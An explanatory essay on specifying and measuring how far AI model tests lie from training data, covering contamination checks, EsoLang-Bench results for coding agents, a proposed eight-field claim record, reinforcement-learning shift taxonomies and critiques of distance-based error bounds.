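Researchers can also **use a model with a public training corpus**. Hupkes and colleagues note that some developers had begun to release such models by 2022. Public weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) aren't enough, because the training data may still be secret. This option limits the choice of model, and results from the open model may not hold for a stronger one with different training data.

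With a public corpus, researchers can also search for near matches to the test items. This takes a lot of computing, and they have to decide what counts as near. A search for "482 + 137" will miss "137 + 482", the sum written out in words, and a web page that explains how to add three-digit numbers. Finding a match is therefore much more informative than finding none.

When the training corpus is secret, researchers can write a new test in the style of an old one and compare the scores. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues that did this with GSM8k, a public set of school math problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% higher on GSM8k than on the new problems, which suggests that test items had leaked into their training data (contamination). This method can expose memorized answers, but both tests contain the same kind of problem, so a good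 score on both doesn't show that a model can handle a new kind.

The easiest option is to **limit the claim to fine-tuning**. "New relative to the COGS training set" is a legitimate claim that anyone can check. But it doesn't show how much of the model's success comes from pretraining, which is often what readers most want to know. Researchers also can't make this kind of claim when they don't fine-tune the model.

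The remaining option is to **build a test that pretraining is unlikely to cover**. Psychologists, who can't control people's previous experience either, have long done this, for example by asking a child for the plural of an invented word such as "wug". A language model would need a new word, since "wug" now appears in many papers. But the more artificial the test is, the less it resembles the tasks people want a model to do.

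### EsoLang-Bench and its later scores

EsoLang-Bench, released in March 2026, applies this last option to computer programming. Sharma and Chopra chose five esoteric languages, invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck programs use only eight symbols to move along a strip of memory and change the numbers on it. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything from a few logical operators, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

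All five languages can in principle express any computation that Python can. The benchmark has 80 problems, which range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program has to pass six tests to count as a solution, with no partial credit. The same problems also work in Python and JavaScript, so Sharma and Chopra could check whether the problems themselves were too hard. The best models solved all 80 in both languages.

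Sharma and Chopra couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they used public code as a stand-in. In May 2026, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had 684,596 repositories tagged as Python. The esoteric languages each had between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer. They also argue that companies have no commercial reason to train models on these languages.

*EsoLang-Bench* tested five models with five prompting methods, all of which included the language's documentation. No model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter, and the best score in any language was 11.2%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. According to the project page's summary of the first version, current models generate code by relying on memorized training data rather than "genuine programming reasoning".

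In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) soon overturned that conclusion in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. Each agent could test its code any number of times and had three attempts to submit a solution. They left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. GPT-5.4 xhigh, which had also taken part in the first tests, now solved 99.7% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

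| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4 xhigh, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 xhigh, as an agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 15.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70.0% |

The agents' logs show that the strongest two often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade such generators, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus solved 27, down from 64. The ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare.

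So part of the success in Brainfuck came from turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. A human programmer might sensibly do the same, but it changes what the score is evidence of. The Python that produced the Brainfuck programs was probably much closer to the pretraining data than the programs themselves, which may have been far from anything in it.

The agents also kept their files from one problem to the next, including any useful code they had written. By the sixtieth problem, an agent could have practiced the language on 59 others. A claim about the later problems should therefore count the session as part of the reference training, because those problems aren't very new relative to the session, even if they are new relative to pretraining.

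The scores also give reason to doubt that scarce training data explains the difficulty. Brainfuck has far more public code than the other languages, yet it gave Sonnet the most trouble. Shakespeare, with only 11 repositories, was easier than Brainfuck for five of the six agents. Brainfuck is hard to write in, and long programs are easy to break. Sharma and Chopra list the deliberately awkward instructions as one source of difficulty, so the gap between 100% in Python and 11.2% in Befunge-98 can't all be due to missing training data. A better comparison would use a new language that is easy to write in.

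### Whether coverage is different from generalization

Suppose a company responds to a poor Brainfuck score by training its next model on a million Brainfuck programs. The new model passes because the test is now well within its training distribution. Someone who needs a Brainfuck program has little reason to care why the model passes.

Hupkes and colleagues mention a general version of this argument, which they call provocative. If a model has learned from an extremely large amount of English text, nearly everything people ask of it may be close to its training data, and it may not need complex forms of generalization. They don't take a side, but say that researchers who believe this about their own setup should say so and explain why.

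The argument is reasonable as long as people's requests stay within what the training covered. Outside that range, two models that looked the same can behave very differently. Reizinger and colleagues showed this by training two more models on their strings of a's and b's, adding helpful data for one and misleading data for the other. All three models did equally well on ordinary test strings, but when given beginnings that had zero probability in training, they differed widely in how often they kept the numbers of a's and b's equal.

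Coverage also has to include problems whose answers never appeared in training. There are about 8 quadrillion ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, far too many for any training corpus to list. A model that adds a random sample of them correctly must have learned something general about addition, even if its training included millions of eight-digit sums. That result doesn't show whether what it learned also works for nine-digit numbers.

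In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. He calls success in the second kind developer-aware generalization. A chess program meets positions it has never seen, but its developers knew it would play chess and could build in whatever chess requires. Its success may reflect their foresight more than its own ability to adapt.

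This matters more now that developers can produce training data on demand. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that knowing a description of a test's distribution is now enough to optimize for it. A developer who reads that a benchmark involves Brainfuck can generate new Brainfuck problems, have a model attempt them and reward the programs that work. The training data need not include any of the benchmark's own problems, so searching it for matches would find nothing. Every test problem would be new to the system but of a kind its developer had anticipated.

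shash42 concludes that fixed benchmarks are dead and that researchers should measure how efficiently models learn from new interactions. But even on this account developers can't prepare for everything, because the number of distributions that someone could describe grows combinatorially and people keep wanting new things.

Chollet's stricter standard is hard to apply to a large language model, because outsiders rarely know what its developers had in mind and the developers haven't read most of its training data. A test can therefore be new to everyone at the company even if the model was trained on similar material. Researchers can usually establish when the test, or a description of it, became public and when the model's training ended. A model whose training ended before March 2026 can't have been trained on data made in response to the publication of EsoLang-Bench, although it could still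 have learned Brainfuck from the 2,000 or so repositories that already existed.

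## Naming what differs between training and test

Once a researcher has named the reference training, the next step is to state how the test differs from it. Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions of human transfer are a good place to start. Some fit AI models better than others, because they were written to describe transfer in people, who forget things, sit in classrooms and take exams.

### Barnett and Ceci's dimensions applied to models

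The "learned skill" dimension applies to models almost unchanged. A model, like a student, may have learned a procedure, a representation or a general principle, and an agent that learns from rewards may also have learned a goal. Which of these was learned affects what transfer to expect. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training, reports that Barnett and Ceci think transfer is most likely when the learner moves from a deep general principle to a specific task, the two tasks have similar requirements, and the new task demands little memory.

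Performance change also applies to models, since researchers can record a model's accuracy, speed and method. Knowledge domain, functional context and social context apply too, because a model can move from arithmetic to bookkeeping, from an exam to a customer's request, or from working alone to working with other agents. Modality might change from typed text to a photograph.

The memory demands of a task have to be defined differently for models. Because a model can reread its whole prompt, they should be defined by how much the prompt and available tools help with the task. An instruction to add, a few solved examples and a calculator each make the task easier in a different way.

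Temporal context changes even more. A stored model doesn't forget anything over ten years, though the world may change. Further training, however, can damage what the model learned earlier. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, found signs of this in π0, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Before fine-tuning on robot demonstrations, they could match the model's internal representation of an action to the right instruction 62.74% of the time. This accuracy fell early in fine-tuning and never returned to that level, even though success on familiar tasks kept rising.

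Physical context, such as the room where a test takes place, still matters for a robot but mostly doesn't apply to a model that only handles text. The closest equivalent for a text model is the hardware or numerical precision it runs on. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) treats changes in these as a possible source of shift.

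Barnett and Ceci's list has no dimension for the relations within a problem or for the problem's size, and models often struggle when either changes. We can't just count these as "context", because that word already has several meanings. According to *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, it often means the physical environment in research on memory for events, the training setting in research on motor skills, and the similarity of materials or mental operations in research on education. Saying that a model generalizes "across contexts" would therefore be about as vague as saying that it generalizes out of distribution.

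*The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition* (Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues, 2014) separates a problem's structure from its surface features. In one of its examples, two probability problems have the same structure but differ on the surface because one involves two events and the other three. For a model, going from two events to three is very different from a change of wording, so problem size needs its own dimension.

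### The eight fields of the claim record

The claim record combines these ideas. It is a synthesis made here, not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether researchers who use it agree more often. It has eight fields:

- **Reference training:** the training against which the test is new.
- **Transferred content:** what is supposed to carry over, such as a procedure, a representation, a principle or a goal.
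- **Size:** quantities such as digits, tokens, reasoning steps or depth of nesting, with their range in training and in the test.
- **Structure:** how known parts combine, and which relations or solution method the problem requires.
- **Surface form:** wording, symbols, notation and layout that can change while the problem stays the same.
- **Context:** the setting, including subject area, purpose, time, available tools and whether the situation looks like a test.
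- **Help given:** any hints, solved examples, tools or chances to practice that the model gets during the test.
- **Measure:** what the researcher recorded, and what counted as a success.

The entry for each of the four dimensions (size, structure, surface form and context) should be "unchanged" only if someone checked and found no difference. If nobody checked, it should be "not checked".

The boundary between size and structure is the hardest to draw, because an extra reasoning step can change either. You can decide by writing down a method that solves the training problems. If it solves the test problem by repeating the same steps in the same arrangement, only the size has changed. If the test problem needs a new kind of step, or if its steps depend on each other in a way they didn't in training, the structure has changed.

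Suppose the training problems are all like this one: Ann is three years older than Bob, Bob is two years older than Carl, and Carl is ten, so how old is Ann? Adding a fourth person to the chain changes the problem's size. Asking for the combined age of Ann and someone from a separate chain changes its structure, because the model has to work out two ages and then add them.

Whether a test requires something new can depend on the method used to solve it. Suppose a model learned from sums of two or three numbers, and the test has five. Someone who keeps a running total only repeats the same step two more times. Someone who adds all the numbers column by column can get carries of 3 and 4, which never occur with three numbers. The record should therefore name the method the researcher had in mind.

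A difference between training and test is one of surface form if a clerk who can't do arithmetic, but has a list of number words, could rewrite the test problem in the training format without changing the answer. Writing 482 as "four hundred eighty-two" changes only the surface form. Switching to base 8 changes the structure, because columns carry at 8 instead of 10.

If a test problem looks just like a training problem once it is removed from its surroundings, only the context has changed, not the surface form.

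A tool can belong in both the "context" and "help given" fields. Context records whether the available tools differ between training and test, while help given records what the model had during the test, even if it had the same tools in training. Solved examples in the prompt count as help, unless the claim is that the test differs from those examples, in which case they are the reference training.

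### An adding model and four tests

Suppose developers take a language model pretrained on web text and fine-tune it on ten million random sums of two numbers, each up to 20 digits long and written in numerals. They then test it on sums of 30-digit numbers, sums with unusually long carry chains, sums written in words, and totals on invoices.

A carry chain is easiest to see in an example:

55,555 + 44,444 = 99,999

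55,555 + 44,445 = 100,000

Raising the last digit by one changes every digit of the answer, because the carry travels all the way to the left. This happens when the digits in each column along the way add up to exactly 9, which has a one-in-ten chance in a random sum. A carry starts in a given column with a probability of about 0.45. In a 20-digit sum it can start in any of ten columns and still have room to travel through ten more, so the probability of such a chain is about

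10 × 0.45 × 0.1¹⁰ = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one in two billion. The ten million training sums almost certainly contain none.

| Field | 30 digits | Long carry chains | Number words | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference training | fine-tuning on random sums | fine-tuning on random sums | fine-tuning on random sums | fine-tuning on random sums |
| Transferred content | column addition | column addition, with carries over any distance | column addition | column addition, and recognizing when to use it |
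| Size | 30 digits; at most 20 in training | unchanged (20 digits) | unchanged (up to 6 digits) | unchanged (two amounts of up to 6 digits) |
| Structure | unchanged | carry travels through 15 columns; almost certainly fewer than 10 in training | unchanged | unchanged |
| Surface form | unchanged | unchanged | English words instead of digits | currency signs, decimal points and labels |
| Context | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | bookkeeping, as part of a customer's request |
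| Help given | none | none | none | none; the request doesn't mention adding |
| Measure | share of totals with every digit right | share of totals with every digit right | share of totals with every digit right | share of invoices with exactly the right total |

The carry-chain test goes under structure because the first digit of the answer now depends on a column much farther away, while the number of digits and columns stays the same. Someone could reasonably classify the length of the chain as size instead, but this would make little difference because the entry gives the number of columns either way.

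The word test uses numbers of up to six digits because a 20-digit number can take 25 English words. If the test used numbers that long, a failure might come from the length of the text instead of the notation.

The invoice in the table is unrealistically simple for the same reason. A real one might list five products with quantities and unit prices, so the model would also have to multiply. It would include numbers that don't belong in the total, such as the date and the invoice number. Dinsmore and colleagues argue that successful transfer includes knowing when not to apply what one has learned, and a model that adds the invoice number to the total does not meet that standard. A realistic invoice is a good test of whether the model is useful to a bookkeeper, but it changes all four dimensions at once, so if the model failed, we couldn't tell which change was responsible.

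The first row of the table limits all four claims. The web text almost certainly contained number words and invoices, so these tests are new only relative to the fine-tuning data. A model trained from scratch on digits alone would be no better for testing number words, because it could not have learned what they mean.

A completed record is easy to write as a sentence. For the first test, the sentence might be: "After fine-tuning on random sums of two numbers of up to 20 digits, the model gave exactly the right total for 70% of 30-digit sums in the same format, without help." The 70% is invented, but everything else comes from the record.

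### The 2026 taxonomy for reinforcement learning

Wibowo and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning researchers call methods robust to "distributional shift", "OOD conditions" or "non-stationarity" after testing only a few particular changes. Their taxonomy, published in June 2026, specifies what changed by splitting one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s, o) p(s′|s, a) p(r|s, a, s′)

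The environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, the environment moves to state s′, and the agent gets reward r. Each factor corresponds to a component that can change, and the first is the state in which an episode starts. Wibowo and colleagues also record whether the change happens between training and evaluation, which they call the OOD regime, or during ongoing interaction, which they call the non-stationary regime. A third regime combines the two.

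They tested the idea in a simulated 30-by-30 grid, where an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They trained agents with three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 250 episodes, then changed one component and continued training for another 150. The scores below, averaged over five runs, range from 0 to 1 and combine success before and after the change with the speed and extent of recovery.

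| Component | Change in the grid | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | coarser rounding of the numbers behind each choice of action | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | obstacles move by one cell at every step | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
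| Reward | smaller rewards and penalties for targets and obstacles, larger cost per move | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN performed best with moving obstacles and PPO worst, but PPO performed best when the view shifted. Several of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Still, someone who tested only one of these changes would have recommended DQN or PPO depending on which change they tested.

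Wibowo and colleagues found similar reversals in published results for a simulated robot hand. Under the hardest color changes, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its training performance and one called SGQN lost 64%. Under the hardest camera changes, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN 43%. (These percentages are approximate, because the researchers read the training scores off published graphs.)

One of their examples shows why comparing data isn't always enough to find out what changed. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera is now mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the distribution of its observations is the same, even though two components, the starting probabilities and the camera, have changed. The mirrored picture might reveal the change, but only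 once the agent moves.

The taxonomy is coarser than the claim record in at least one respect. For a driving simulator, Wibowo and colleagues classify both new weather and new road layouts under the initial state. A method called SVEA did about 8% better in the easiest new weather than in training, but lost 96% of its performance on new roads with features such as roundabouts and tunnels. In the claim record, the weather would go under surface form and the roads under structure, which seems more informative here.

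Their taxonomy, however, separates changes in rewards from changes in how the environment works, while the claim record would put both under structure. Their protocol also includes a run without any shift and limits conclusions to the components, regimes and changes tested. They classified eleven earlier studies, which they did not choose systematically, and found that none had tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation.

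### Five named axes for a robot

In July 2026, Xu and colleagues did something similar in a single experiment. They fine-tuned π0 to control a two-armed robot, using 200 demonstrations for each of eight tasks. They trained a second version with a method they call semantic anchoring, which pulls the model's internal representations of actions toward another model's representations of the instructions. They then tested both versions on putting fruit on a plate under five kinds of change.

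| Axis | What changes | Closest field in the claim record | Success of π0 | Success with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | none | 75.0% | 92.5% |
| Language | paraphrased instructions | surface form | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Position | objects beyond the range of positions in training | size | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Object | familiar objects in new shapes or sizes, and new objects such as a mango | surface form, perhaps structure | 52.5% | 77.5% |
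| Visual | new tablecloths and distracting objects | context | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Task | new pairings of familiar objects and destinations | structure | 30.0% | 60.0% |

The average over the five axes is 49.5% for the ordinary version and 71.0% for the anchored one. The separate rows show that paraphrasing made no difference to the ordinary version, while new pairings cut its success from 75% to 30%. A paper that reported only the averages would have left this out. Someone who wants a robot to follow reworded requests would draw quite different conclusions from these results than someone who wants it to move familiar objects to new places.

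Xu and colleagues also tested two older methods that don't take written instructions. For these methods, they left the language, task and average results blank so readers wouldn't mistake an average over three axes for one over five.

The object axis is less clear because it combines a differently shaped plate with a fruit absent from the demonstrations. The fruit, a mango, may not be new to π0, which builds on a model already trained on images and text. With 20 trials per task, the 10-percentage-point gap on the language axis could easily be due to chance.

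### Comparison with other schemes

Some researchers cite Barnett and Ceci without keeping their dimensions separate. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (Doleh and Chinnam, 2026) proposes nine dimensions for assessing how AI systems think, including knowledge transfer, which it would measure by accuracy along a single gradient from near to far. Placing tasks on that gradient requires deciding whether an invoice is farther from a bare sum than a 30-digit number is, and there is no good way to decide that.

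| Scheme | What it records | Main difference from the claim record |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Ceci | nine dimensions of human transfer | no separate dimensions for size and structure |
| Dinsmore and colleagues | near or far subject, crossed with surface or structural features | treats a change in the number of events as a surface change |
| Farquhar and Gal | four types of out-of-distribution data | describes where test data come from more than what changed |
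| Hupkes and colleagues | five axes for experiments on language models | includes the researchers' motivation, but no field for help |
| Wibowo and colleagues | the changed component and when it changed | separates rewards from dynamics, but not appearance from layout |
| Xu and colleagues | five axes for a robot's task | more concrete, but specific to handling objects |
| Doleh and Chinnam | one near-to-far gradient for knowledge transfer | doesn't show which dimension makes a test far |

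### Whether the list is arbitrary

The seven schemes have seven different lists, which is some reason to think that any such list is arbitrary. Even researchers who study the same kind of robot model disagree. The benchmark LIBERO-Pro, which Xu and colleagues also used, has five axes of its own: paraphrased language, swapped objects, new task combinations, changed environments and replaced objects.

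The choice of dimensions is partly arbitrary, but some lists are better than others. It makes sense to split a dimension when changes within it lead to very different results, as with new weather and new roads in SVEA, and to drop one that hardly ever affects the result, such as the room where someone types a question to a chatbot. These decisions depend on current models and tasks, so a good list for 2026 may need changes later.

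Wibowo and colleagues have a stronger answer because their list comes from the rules of probability. If the joint distribution of a step differs before and after a change, at least one of the five components must have changed. The claim record has no such guarantee. If the larger number always came first in the training sums but not in the test, a researcher who didn't notice would write "unchanged" in good faith. Publishing the program that generated both sets would let other people look for differences that the researcher missed.

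### Dimensions that interact

Dinsmore and colleagues raise a different objection, that taxonomies typically consider only one dimension at a time, although learning depends on several at once. They had 178 people solve problems that varied in both subject and type of similarity. Prior knowledge predicted success only when the structural features of the problems differed. Researchers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether prior knowledge matters, depending on whether they used structurally similar or structurally different problems.

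Models may well behave the same way. Suppose the adding model gets 90% of 30-digit sums right, and 90% of ordinary-length sums written in words. If the two difficulties were independent, it should get about 81% right when 30-digit sums are written in words. But it might get only 20%, because it fails to keep track of its position in such a long string of words. The two separate scores wouldn't predict this, so a claim about the combination needs to be tested directly.

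The opposite mistake is to test changes only in combination. In another benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues examined, PIE-G lost about 30% of its performance when the background of a simulated robot arm changed, and about 60% when the lighting also moved and the arm changed color. We can't tell from these two results how much moving the lighting alone would have reduced performance.

Four dimensions that can each change or stay the same give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, including the one where nothing changes. Testing all of them is easy for a model that adds numbers, because a program can generate the sums and check the answers. For a robot that needs someone to reset the table after every attempt, 20 trials of each combination would mean 320 attempts per task. It would be more sensible to test each dimension alone and then the few combinations likely to come up in use, such as a paraphrased request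 to put a familiar object in a new place.

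## Measuring how far a test lies from training

After naming what differs between training and test, the third step is to state how large the difference is. For a model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, tests with 21-digit and 100-digit numbers both change the size of the problem, but success on the 100-digit test would be much more impressive. Statisticians have invented many ways to compute a distance between two distributions, but these are less useful here than one might hope.

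### Total variation distance

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome, then halves the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. Suppose a model learns from problems with lengths from 1 to 20, all equally common, so each length has a probability of 0.05. In a test with lengths from 1 to 25, each has a probability of 0.04. The twenty familiar lengths differ by 0.01 each and the five new ones by 0.04 each:

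TV = ½ (20 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.04) = 0.2

(This assumes that problems of the same length come from the same distribution in the training and test sets.) A model that solves every problem up to length 20 and none that are longer will still score 80% on this test. A reader who sees "80% accuracy out of distribution" could easily conclude that the model can solve longer problems, although it solved none of them.

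| Lengths in the test | Total variation distance from training | Score of a model that fails above length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 to 25 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 to 10 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 21 only | 1 | 0% |
| 100 only | 1 | 0% |

The test with lengths from 1 to 10 contains nothing new, but by this measure it is farther from training than the test that goes up to 25. A worse problem is that the tests in the last two rows both have the maximum distance, because neither overlaps with training. The measure therefore can't rank length 100 as farther than length 21.

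*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026), which compares language models with each other, favors total variation distance because it has a clear scale and limits how much any test score can change. Many researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. KL divergence doesn't help here because it is infinite in both directions for the tests at length 21 only and length 100 only.

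A large distance also doesn't mean a model will fail. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), the training problems needed at most four reasoning steps, and those in the hardest test needed up to eleven. The number of steps was uniformly distributed in both sets, so the total variation distance between them was 7/11, or about 0.64. The model still generalized to the longer problems.

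### Zhao and colleagues' letter experiments

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, try to explain language models' failures by how far the test lies from the training data. They study chain-of-thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. They hypothesize that this working reproduces patterns from training and gets worse as the test moves away from the training data in task, length or format. These three dimensions correspond roughly to structure, size and surface form.

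To control the training data, the researchers trained small language models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. A typical problem consists of a four-letter string and two operations to perform on it. One operation, R, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The other, S, moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction to do R and then S, the model should write NCCY as its working and CCYN as its answer. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible strings.

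In one set of experiments, the test always required R twice, while the operations in training varied. Exact match is the share of responses in which both the working and the answer are perfect. Edit distance measures how much a response would have to change to be correct.

| Condition | Operations in training | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | R then R | 100% | 0 |
| New combination | R then S; S then R; S then S | 0.01% | 0.13 |
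| Partly new | R then S | 0% | 0.17 |
| New | S then S | 0% | 0.30 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, but the exact-match scores overstate the collapse. With new combinations, the models' reasoning steps were entirely correct and only the final answers were wrong, apparently because the models copied the familiar path of R followed by S. In the last row, the symbol for R never appeared in training, so the model had no way to learn what R does, and a person with the same training would also have failed.

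Some of the successes are misleading too. R and S give the same result in either order, so a model trained only on R then S could get the right answer for S then R while writing the wrong intermediate steps. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports more broadly that models trained only on final answers appear to generalize when different sequences of operations in training and test amount to the same function. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, which gives a different result before S than after it. When they trained a model on one order and tested it on the other, exact match was 0%.

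A model trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given five letters, it would answer with four. Overlap with the correct text, measured from 0 to 1, fell more gradually, from 0.62 for five letters to 0.48 for six. Models also did well on the numbers of steps covered in training and failed on the others.

To vary the format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the test prompts. Accuracy fell as they changed more symbols, and insertions lowered it the most. But some of these edits also change the problem. In one example, a deletion removes one of the two operations, so the model has to perform one step instead of two and the correct answer is different. In the claim record, this change would go under size.

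The models recovered quickly after fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the data with the new operations, which is about 69 examples if the total is the 456,976 strings. Zhao and colleagues call this fine-tuning a patch that slightly enlarges what counts as in-distribution. That seems too dismissive, because a model can't handle hundreds of thousands of strings by memorizing 69 of them. It must have generalized across strings once it had a little information about the new operations.

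### What the error bound proves

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem that limits a model's error by its distance from training. The version they prove is:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B · TV + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the average loss on the test distribution, R̂_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. The bound is supposed to hold with probability 1 − δ.

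The middle term is B at a distance of 0.5 and 2B at a distance of 1. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound rules nothing out at either distance. A more careful derivation would replace 2B with B, because the loss also can't be negative. The resulting bound is exact for the test with lengths from 1 to 25. It allows a model with no errors in training to have an error rate of up to 20% on that test, which is the rate of the model that fails above length 20. But it still rules nothing out at a distance of 1.

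That covers most of the experiments that the theorem is meant to explain. None of the test problems in the lower three rows of the table occurs in training, so the distance from training is 1 in all three, as it is for every new string length. The theorem therefore can't explain why edit distance rises from 0.13 to 0.30, or why six letters are harder than five. It also gives only an upper limit. A model with no errors at a distance of 1 would be consistent with it, so the theorem gives no reason to expect performance to fall as distance grows.

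Zhao and colleagues define separate measures for task, length and format, but their proof covers only total variation. Their length measure is also circular. They assume that error rises along a particular curve as the gap in length grows, fit the curve's width to the results, and then define the distance in length by the extra error. The measure therefore can't be evidence that distance causes error.

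The proof also has a flaw in its last term, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality limits how far the average of n independent measurements is likely to be from the true average. Using it here requires a model chosen before seeing the n examples, but Zhao and colleagues apply it to a model fitted to those same examples.

To see why this matters, imagine a "model" that is just a list of 10,000 random sums of eight-digit numbers with their answers. It makes no errors on those sums. With n = 10,000, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012, so the formula would put its error rate on new sums from the same distribution at no more than 1.2%. The true rate is almost 100%. (In the main text, Zhao and colleagues state the theorem with the true training risk instead of the average over the examples. That version does hold for fitted models, but it doesn't need the last term,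 and nobody can observe the true risk.)

A valid bound for a fitted model has to account for how much freedom the training had. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the model learned. The list of 10,000 sums would get a large penalty because it takes many bits to describe. To get a useful bound for a model with 4 billion parameters, they had to drastically compress the changes made by fine-tuning. The bound came within 6 to 11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy, but it applies only when the test distribution is the same as the training distribution.

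Zhu and colleagues point out that the penalty disappears if someone has a set of labeled examples from the new distribution that weren't used to choose the model. With 1,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured one. This method tests the model on the new problems directly, so it needs no measure of distance.

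### Larger models and a contrary result

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that such a tiny model can't support conclusions about reasoning in general. He argues that the problems require only computation, applying fixed operations to letters, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing direction when one fails. He also complains that the paper has no comparison with people, who often struggle outside their own field.

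Zhao and colleagues partly answer the point about size. They repeated the experiments with models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found similar patterns. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter problems. Both scored 100% on the familiar task, but only 8.52% and 0.01% on new combinations. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.26% on three-step problems.

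So small size alone doesn't explain the failures. But the fine-tuning was long and narrow, with 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples including repeats. A model that sees only two-step problems for that long may learn always to take two steps. This would explain why it fails on single-step problems, which are very unlikely to be too hard for it. The results are good evidence about models trained this way, but weaker evidence about models that learned from varied problems.

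In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got a much more favorable result on another artificial task with sequences of operations. Models trained on written steps generalized from short chains to longer ones, while models trained without them failed. It was crucial that the written steps tracked the current state of the problem. Both studies change the number of steps in an artificial task, so distance alone probably doesn't account for the different outcomes.

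### Other measures of distance

The Wasserstein distance distinguishes a test at length 21 from one at length 100. It is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. From training lengths of 1 to 20, it is 10.5 to the test at length 21 and 89.5 to the test at length 100. The measure needs a unit, which is obvious for length, but nobody knows how many units separate a sum in digits from a sum in words, or algebra from physics. The measure also counts easy changes. The test with lengths from 1 to 10 contains only lengths seen in training, but its distance is 5, twice that of the test with lengths from 1 to 25.

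Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proposed a distance that depends on the kind of model. It considers every pair of models in a given class and asks how much more often the two disagree on one distribution than on the other. The largest such difference is d, and it gives a bound:

test error ≤ training error + d + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on training and test data that any single model in the class could achieve.

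This measure usefully ignores differences that the models can't detect. If the models in the class use only the last digit of each number, then 100-digit sums are no farther away than 20-digit ones, provided that the last digits have the same distribution. But a large neural network can easily count digits, so for a flexible class of networks, d will be close to 1 whether the test numbers have 21 digits or 100.

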